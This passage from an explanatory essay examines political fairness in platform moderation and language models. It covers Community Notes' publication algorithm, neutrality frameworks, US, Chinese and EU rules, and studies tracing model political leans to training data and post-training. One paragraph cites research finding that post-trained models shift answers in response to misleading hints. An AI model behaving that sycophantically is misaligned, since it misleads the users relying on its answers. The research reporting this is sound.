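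### Late notes and missing notes

Most proposed notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) examined 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 11%. Meta, which built its own version from X's code, reported in September 2025 that it published about 6%. Some unpublished notes deserve to stay hidden, but many don't. In its March 2026 opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cited a study that found users never saw the note on 74% of misleading X posts for which an accurate one had been proposed.

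Published notes also arrive late, with estimates of the average delay on X ranging from 26 to 66 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes cut reposting by 45% to 62%, but also evidence that notes have tended to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. If a note halves the remaining engagement, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Part of the delay comes from the penalty on intercepts. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings with no sign of helpfulness to every note. With *k* real ratings, the intercept shrinks by a factor of *k*/(*k* + 9). Note 2's intercept of 0.525 would be 0.36 after 20 ratings of the same quality, and it would need about 29 to reach 0.40. The penalty keeps X from publishing a note because a few of its author's friends liked it, but many good notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte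 found that, of 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the intercept test, 34% would pass with enough further ratings like those they already had. A shortage of raters, rather than disagreement between the camps, is holding these notes back.

The algorithm can even count support against a note. Suppose a note has just reached the threshold, and a generous user, whose ratings average 0.7, marks it helpful. That rating is only 0.3 above the user's average, less than the 0.40 the note must average, so the note can drop below the threshold. This violates monotonicity, the principle that extra support should never hurt, which comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

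Laprevotte proposes a rule that has this property. X would publish a note if its ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes it had already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition in each camp. The note would also have to qualify even after one more hostile rating. In a test on past data, adding the rule to X's system would have published 39% more notes. Randomly chosen raters found 85.8% of the additions helpful, compared with 90.8% of everything X published. The rule would make it harder to suppress notes but easier for coordinated accounts to get them published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

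### Which public counts

Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match, and leave the question open. Santurkar and colleagues used American adults as their reference group, but much of the world uses the same products. Even among Americans, no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The people entitled to vote in an election are a reasonable choice for questions about it, but people outside the electorate also have a stake in issues such as climate policy or a foreign war.

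Community Notes reflects the opinions of whoever volunteers to rate notes, and the camps into which its algorithm sorts these raters may not be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that if raters in some country divided mainly over memes or a soccer star, the algorithm would learn that division. A note could then win approval from both camps even if everyone who approved of it supported the same party.

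### When most people are wrong

If 40% of the public believes a false claim about how votes are counted, a chatbot that matched the public exactly would repeat it to 40% of users. For this kind of reason, Santurkar and colleagues warn developers not to treat their score as a target. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar says models should align more closely with public opinion, but the article adds that an exact match could be a problematic goal.

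Pluralists usually reply that their standards apply only where no answer is established, but Sorensen and colleagues' definitions don't fully ensure this. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The false claim about vote counting passes the second test. Sorensen and colleagues do allow developers to impose further restrictions, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A sounder rule would settle factual questions by evidence first and use public opinion only for what remains, though people also disagree about which questions are settled.

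Bridging offers some protection against popular errors, because a falsehood has to appeal to both camps to pass. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But the formula doesn't check notes against the facts, so an error that both camps share can still pass.

### Whether minorities disappear

The Oversight Board's most serious objection is that two camps may agree on a note because they share a prejudice against a religious or ethnic minority. The hostile note would then be published as consensus. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majorities dominate notes in India, where caste, religion, language and party overlap. The Board couldn't tell how common the problem is.

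Experts on bridging told the Board that an algorithm could take several divisions into account at once. X still uses one, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more as its data grow. In the early American data, a second factor barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. That is a reason to keep the model simple in the United States, but it is weak evidence for doing the same in India. Accounting for more divisions also wouldn't help a minority with hardly any members among the raters.

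Steering a chatbot towards a minority's views may produce a stereotype of them instead. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' answers with a national American survey and found that the models made social groups look much more uniform than they are.

Social choice theory offers a more general reply, which is that averaging is only one way to combine opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest assembling a jury that represents the population, estimating the value *u* that each of its *n* members places on an answer, and combining the values with a formula such as

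*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *u*^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors receive. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest score from any juror. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. Suppose eight of ten jurors give one answer 9 points and the other two give it 1, while all ten give a second answer 6. The averages are 7.4 and 6, so the first answer wins. At α = 1 the results are 5.8 and 6, so the second wins narrowly. At very high α the results are close to 1 and 6.

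This makes the treatment of minorities an explicit choice that someone has to make. A high α lets anyone who hates an answer, including a fanatic, veto it. The formula also assumes that one person's score of 6 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

### Whether agreement is bland

A system that rewards agreement may provide little help on the subjects where people need it most. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, told the Oversight Board that about half of the notes it examined were about "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on charged political events often went unpublished. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information shared 1,060 posts, and only one of those posts received a note.

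Defenders of bridging told the Board that high thresholds keep any one faction from taking over the program, and that limited agreement is still useful. Some notes may also go unpublished because there are too few raters, a shortage that a platform can fix without lowering its standards. Overton pluralism avoids blandness in another way, because a chatbot can present three sharply opposed views without anyone having to agree with all of them.

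The defence of high thresholds is convincing for notes, which appear on other people's posts and seem to carry the platform's authority, but it is weaker for feeds. New political causes often begin with support from only one side, or from almost nobody, and a feed that showed only what both sides already liked would give their supporters little chance to persuade anyone else.

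## The case that fairness depends on who controls the system

A platform that adopts equal error rates, calibration, paired prompts or bridging still has to decide which posts break a rule, which subjects mirror each other or whose opinions count. Usually a few employees decide, and users never learn who they are. Supporters of the fifth view think who makes these decisions matters more than which formula the platform chooses. They argue that no formula is neutral, so a system is fair only if the people subject to it can influence the standard and challenge the results.

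### What fairness metrics leave out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts and employers, and that it is a mistake to ask whether a piece of software is fair on its own. Programmers learn to treat a program as a set of inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, and researchers do the same when they measure only a classifier's error rates. The paper describes five traps that result, two of which are easy to see in content moderation.

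"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the Framing Trap, which is testing only part of the system that produces an outcome. Its example is a risk score that judges can follow, ignore, or follow only for some defendants, so a fairness guarantee for the score guarantees little about who goes to jail. On platforms, human reviewers play the role of the judges. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of each side's innocent posts, 60 of Party A's and 80 of Party B's. If reviewers then checked every flag but read B's slogans more charitably, they might restore 60 of B's 80 posts and only 15 of A's 60. The platform would then have removed 7.5% of A's innocent posts and 2.5% of B's. The classifier's false positive rates would still be equal, but A's innocent posts would be three times as likely to be removed.

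The Ripple Effect Trap means overlooking how people change their behaviour once software is introduced. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, and moderators may stop reading a post closely once they see that a classifier has scored it at 95%. Users replace words that the classifier catches with code words, and organised groups report their opponents' posts in bulk. Testing the classifier on last year's posts would miss these changes in behaviour.

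Selbst and colleagues also object to defining fairness by outcomes. Firing someone because of their race is illegal and firing them for poor work is not, although the outcome is the same. Hardt and colleagues similarly prove that two very different classifiers can produce the same statistics. People also argue about what fairness means and change their minds, and a company that writes one definition into code settles the argument for everyone else. Selbst and colleagues extend this criticism to researchers, who may listen mainly to groups they already know, while the people affected by the technology often have little say.

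A platform can avoid the Framing Trap fairly easily by calculating error rates after review and appeal instead of before. This fits Selbst and colleagues' advice to include at least one human or institutional element in the analysis. But they admit that nobody can design for every social influence, and they give no clear way to tell when a test has included enough of them. A platform that took the whole argument literally could therefore never show that it had passed.

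### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, have similar doubts about chatbots. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give four main reasons why no system can fully achieve it:

- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is also a position.
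- Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the effects of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

They add that training data and the people who judge answers are biased, and that a model whose answers vary at random could be neutral on average but still favour one side in a particular conversation.

These arguments show that no system can be neutral in every sense, but they are weaker against narrower aims. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot refuses Republican requests more often than Democratic ones without deciding where the political centre is. Courts regularly infer people's intentions from evidence. A random slip in one conversation isn't political bias if bias means a systematic difference. Fisher and colleagues accept much of this. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality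 can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to single answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to the market.

| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information, and creates bias if the model refuses one side more |
| Avoidance | Offering related facts without answering | Frustrates users, and the choice of facts can hint at an answer |
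| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns | Rules out useful personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's politics | May reinforce what users already believe |
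| System transparency | Publishing a system's biases and their sources | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relying on many systems with different biases | Users need to know each system's bias |

Some approximations of neutrality conflict. A chatbot gives a socialist and a libertarian the same answer about rent control under uniform neutrality, but different answers under reflective neutrality. Calling both approximations of neutrality leaves the developer to choose between them, and supporters of the fifth view object to that.

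Fisher and colleagues' tests show how much depends on who sets the standard. They decided how models should respond to each type of question, then checked how often several models did so. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to their standard overall, presenting several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it on about 21% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 8%. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary for policymakers, reports that across ten models the open-source ones showed more political bias overall. GPT-4o also graded the answers, which may have helped its score, and a human check of 15 answers per dataset found only 75% agreement.

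Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers counted this against it because they had decided that such questions needed a direct answer. But the declaration includes a right to medical care, and American parties disagree about whether the government should guarantee that.

### Why imperfect standards can still help

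People who favour numerical standards can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. If a platform drops its standards because none of them is neutral, the people who run it are freer to do as they like, and the public gains no power. Like a speed limit, a published limit on the gap in false positive rates between groups can be somewhat arbitrary and still let a journalist or regulator show that the company has broken it.

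A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result. After an open debate, a majority of users might vote for a rule that removes a minority's ordinary opinions. The minority would still have a good complaint, and one way to prove it is to measure whose posts are removed.

This reply is convincing if the standard is precise and binds the people who hold the power. Government rules show what can happen when one condition fails.

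### The American rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising accuracy when users ask for facts, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

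The order gives examples of the failures it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, and another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, predicts charges of censorship and argues that the aim is to base government systems on facts. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it warns against regulating how private companies' models work.

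These arguments are reasonable. A public agency shouldn't pay for a history tool that gets history wrong, and a model that celebrates every race but one fails any paired test. But the only dogma the order names is associated with the left. Its general wording could also cover a right-wing slant, though none of its examples do. And a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for everyone to keep a government contract.

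In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued guidance on the principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the office's director, Vought, restated the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask each vendor, at a minimum, for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, descriptions of content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts. The guidance expires after two years. National security systems are exempt, but agencies are encouraged to apply the guidance to them where practicable. Hickok (2026),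 in the online magazine Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further in the first draft of its contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft, released in March, named DEI again and dropped the exception for judgements that users ask for or can see. It barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, and it let the government test systems on benchmarks it didn't have to disclose.

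Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the draft a setback for AI safeguards, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The law firm Baker Botts warns in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft had no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

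The June draft left out DEI but set a stricter standard for contractors. They now had to "ensure" that a system followed the principles, whereas the March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts" (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). Will (2026) describes industry's objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A contractors' association said that companies supplying someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its software platform, urged the GSA to withdraw the rule.

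The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, requires contractors to promise less than the June draft did but gives the government more freedom to suspend their models. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. If the government cancels an order because a contractor broke the terms, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order's value toward removal costs. The government may still test for bias, for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

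The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The memo comes with three templates that military buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The first helps them choose how much disclosure to require, the second lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides contract language. A company selling the same model to a civilian agency and to the Army might therefore have to promise reasonable efforts at objectivity in one contract and ideological neutrality in the other.

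### What counts as unsolicited ideological content

Both "unsolicited" and "ideological" are open to interpretation. Suppose a federal employee asks for a summary of a study on deaths in childbirth, and the model mentions that the rates differ by race. Officials might disagree about whether this is a relevant finding or ideology. Or suppose the employee asks for the case for a tariff. Under Anthropic's instructions, Claude would add economists' objections, which could count as balance or as unsolicited content, depending on who runs the test.

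Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase to label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Others were more relieved. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Anex-Ries calls the final version a better balance that leaves less room for political weaponisation, though a determined official could still pressure a vendor.

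A later Democratic administration could apply the same words to a model that volunteers religious objections to abortion. People who trust the current officials with this power should ask whether they would trust the other party's officials with it. A narrower clause could define bias as a difference in how a model treats paired prompts, require that at least a sample of the prompts be published, and let vendors dispute pairs that don't match. Somebody would still have to choose the pairs, but vendors and the public could see that choice and argue about it.

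Challenging the current rules is difficult. Like most such orders, the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Citizens who use an agency's chatbot also have no formal role in setting its standard. But the GSA changed the clause after two rounds of public comment, and it plans another round before making the clause a permanent regulation. Public comment probably did more here than any metric to limit what the government could demand.

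### China and the European Union

China's rules are far more restrictive and, in places, more precise. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

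A 2024 technical standard adds numerical targets. A model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by refusing everything political. Outsiders could measure compliance quite exactly, but that wouldn't make the system fair to a dissident. The standard constrains the companies that have to meet it, but not the government that wrote it.

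The European Union's Digital Services Act relies more on procedure. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose, including risks to civic discourse and elections. They must reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A platform that removes a user's post must give reasons, and the user can appeal to the company and then to an outside dispute body.

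Of the three sets of rules, the EU's comes closest to what supporters of the fifth view want, because it lets ordinary users challenge decisions. However, the act doesn't define harm to civic discourse, so platforms can largely choose what to measure. One platform could report how often it wrongly removes each party's posts, while another could report only how many fake accounts it deleted. Some American Republicans object that the same vagueness lets the Commission pressure platforms into removing lawful conservative speech. Whether or not that has happened, a regulator that can impose large fines under an undefined standard needs checks on its own power.

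### Audits, disclosure, competition and choice

Outside audits would address Hickok's complaint that vendors evaluate themselves. But an auditor has to measure a system against a standard someone else chose, and may depend on the company for fees and data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Audits also go out of date when a company updates its model. The GSA's clause requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, but the contractor is usually the first to judge whether a change is material.

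Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to make disclosure more useful. It would show a model's leanings on economic, social and other issues, along with their possible sources, and would differ between countries and languages. They leave open who should design it. They also cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias, so a label may not protect the users it informs. Published instructions are also reliable only until the developer changes them, as xAI has repeatedly done with its chatbot Grok.

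Competition could produce something like a newspaper market, in which every outlet has a slant and readers can compare them. According to Fisher and colleagues, AI had no such market as of early 2025, because most models leaned liberal. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and models trained on similar text may offer less variety than newspapers do. Switching feeds is also harder than switching chatbots, because someone who leaves X loses their audience there.

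User choice avoids imposing a single standard on everyone, but people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, so many would probably choose one that does. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, though the company still decides how that feed ranks posts. Choice also works only for decisions that can differ between readers, such as ranking and warning labels. Deleting a post removes it for everyone, including readers who would have chosen to see it.

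## Where a language model's political lean comes from

Fisher and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that most models leaned liberal, even though the companies that built them have very different owners. One explanation is that the companies pretrained their models on much the same text. Another is that post-training, in which developers reward some answers over others, pushed the models in the same direction. A developer can redo post-training fairly cheaply, but changing the pretraining text means training the model again from scratch. The source of the lean also affects who is responsible. Perhaps nobody chose a lean that came from web text, but one that came from post-training is a result of the company's choices, even if it wasn't thinking about politics when it made them.

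### How politics gets into the text

Pretraining text comes largely from crawlers, programs that copy public web pages, so people who write a lot online influence a model more than people who don't. The kind of writing also affects a model's political lean. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that BERT, an early Google model, and its relatives were more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. The paper suggests that early models learned more from books, which tend to be less liberal than recent web pages, though post-training may also have affected the later GPT models.

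Crawlers can copy only what publishers leave open. Many commercial news sites charge readers or try to block AI companies, and the *New York Times* has sued over the use of its articles. State-owned outlets depend less on subscribers and are often free to read. Waight, Yang and colleagues suggest in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that this makes state media more likely to end up in training data, though they didn't measure the effect of paywalls.

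Developers then filter out pages that look like spam or poor writing. This could remove more of one side's text than the other's, but the effect on political balance may be small. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared four pretraining collections and found nearly the same pattern of policy positions in all of them, although developers had filtered some much more heavily than others. The positions differed mainly in strength, especially on economic and foreign policy.

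Some filters are openly political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered their Russian-language text for state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages make the official view look more popular than it is. That is a good reason to filter, but the developer must decide which opinions are common only because a government has suppressed other views.

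### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues traced the Chinese government's influence from newspapers to chatbots' answers. They started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They searched for long passages matching these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models.

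About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would miss most of this text. Commercial models were probably trained on this text too. Given the first ten words of a phrase typical of state media, they completed the phrase correctly 3% to 10% of the time.

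To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

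This is good evidence that pretraining text can cause a political lean and that post-training doesn't necessarily remove it. The effect may be a different size in commercial models, because Llama 2 had little earlier training on Chinese text and the scripted articles came at the end of its pretraining.

Commercial models show the expected pattern. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government in 75% of cases. For questions unrelated to China, the language made no difference. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Other differences between these countries could explain part of that correlation. Languages with little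 text are probably the most exposed, since a government can more easily dominate it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that the state media share of web data is as high as 17.8% for Uyghur.

### Early experiments with partisan text

Feng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on American politics in 2023. They further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit, after removing posts that looked hateful. They then gave the models the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate an economic and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative).

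Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right, but most shifts were small. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Training on more text and repeating it more often didn't push the model to either extreme.

The researchers then trained RoBERTa and its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Every version learned from the same labelled examples, so any difference had to come from the text it was trained on earlier. The table shows how accurately the hate speech classifiers handled posts aimed at each of four groups.

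| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Right-wing news | 88.8% | 88.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0% | 88.4% | 86.9% | 83.7% |

The versions trained on left-wing text were better at classifying posts about black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-wing text were slightly better with posts about white people. Results for posts about men showed no clear pattern, since training on right-wing news gave the best result and training on right-wing Reddit the worst. In misinformation detection, each side's models were stricter with the other side's media. The right-wing models failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump that crime was reaching record levels, and the left-wing models failed to flag a false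 claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint.

Most of these gaps are only one or two percentage points, and overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed, so a company that checked only the overall figure would miss them. The gaps also mean that a platform could recruit its labellers evenly from both parties and still get a classifier with a political tilt. Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single version.

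### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

These experiments show how partisan text can affect a model when researchers add it on purpose. Ceron and colleagues instead measured the politics of the text that developers actually used. This is possible only for models with published training data, and they chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose data overlap little. They aimed for random samples of 500,000 documents from the largest collection and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text.

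Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one model chose left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label.

| Training data | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
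| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. Post-training data contained less politics, but what it did contain was more one-sided.

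The classifier makes many mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it recognised 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, it recognised 81% and 89%. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

Mistakes on neutral documents could matter more, because about 95% of the text is neutral. In the news test, the classifier gave 14% of neutral articles a political label. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labelled only about 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But even a 1% error rate would account for about a sixth of those labels. The actual rate is unknown, because the test on web documents included no neutral ones.

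As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. In three of the collections, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents the researchers could match. This agrees with the classifier, but 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) counted as left-leaning. The result therefore reflects the politics of America's most visited news sites more than how anyone selected the training data.

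### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' own positions on eight policy issues. They scored the documents by subtracting the number opposing a policy from the number supporting it and dividing by the total of the two. To measure the models' positions, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting advice websites, varying the wording to make sure the position was stable.

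The correlation between documents and models averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, it was 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training and 0.96 after training on example answers. For Pythia, it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

These figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98. The eight data points are also not fully independent. Four of the issues are policies the left usually supports, such as expanded welfare, and four are policies the right usually supports, such as limits on migration. In every dataset, the documents on balance supported the first four and opposed the others. Any model that leaned left on all eight issues would therefore have a high correlation, whatever caused its lean.

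The four pretraining collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match a collection it had never seen about as well as its own, so a close match with its own collection can't show that this text was responsible for the model's lean. Ceron and colleagues accept that they found an association and haven't shown that changing the data would change the model. A better test would check whether each model matches its own collection on many narrow issues where the collections disagree.

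### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, which studies bias between countries instead of parties. They compared seven open models from American, French and Chinese companies with the models' base versions, which had only been pretrained.

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether it was an accident. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers tried 28 pairs of countries, swapped the order of the names, and varied which country was the aggressor. They based the main results on the 31 scenarios where models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions,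 as a real preference would require.

The score is the log-odds of favouring China:

log *P*(China) − log *P*(other country)

Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The scores for the four Chinese models, with questions in English, were:

| Model | Company | Base version | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
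| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Telling it to be neutral weakened the preference but didn't remove it. The preference extended to invented countries. Qwen favoured one called Zhaodong and disfavoured one called Bretherland.

The other results are less dramatic. Baichuan and GLM moved towards China but ended close to neutral, and Yi moved away from it. GLM's base version already had a strong preference, possibly because its developer had trained it on some post-training data. All three Western models moved against China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction their maker's location would suggest, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. Even Qwen's preference depended on the format. When it gave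 a sentence or two of reasoning first, it chose China and the other country about equally often, although its probabilities still leaned slightly towards China.

The language of the question also affected the scores. Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when asked in English and +0.45 when asked in French. The English score is unreliable because Mistral put only 9% of its probability on either of the two permitted answers. Asking in Chinese made five of the seven post-trained models more favourable to China but lowered Qwen's score to +1.92.

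All seven base models also became more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, mostly by small amounts. Post-training can't explain this, because base models haven't had any, unless developers mixed post-training data into pretraining. Waight and colleagues' account would predict the shift, which is evidence that the training data matter.

### How both findings could hold

The studies by Ceron and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent tested different things and had no models in common. Ceron and colleagues studied left and right positions on domestic and foreign policy, and mainly looked at whether a model's positions lean the same way as its training text. Bladon and Bent studied sympathy for countries, and looked at how strong a preference is at each stage.

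A hypothetical base model takes the left-wing side of an issue 55% of the time because its pretraining text leans slightly left. Post-training raises the figure to 95%. Pretraining set the direction of the lean and post-training added most of its strength, so researchers would attribute the lean to different stages depending on which of the two they studied.

Base models' opinions are also hard to measure by asking questions, because these models continue text in the style of many different writers, and a near-neutral average can hide strong opinions on both sides. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that most of the base models it tested hardly ever changed their answers in response to misleading hints, while the post-trained versions did so far more often. Post-training may therefore make a model more responsive to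 details in a question, including the names of countries. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or only makes it visible to their test. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, supports the second possibility for party politics. It concludes that post-training is shallow and leaves the model's underlying partisan structure intact.

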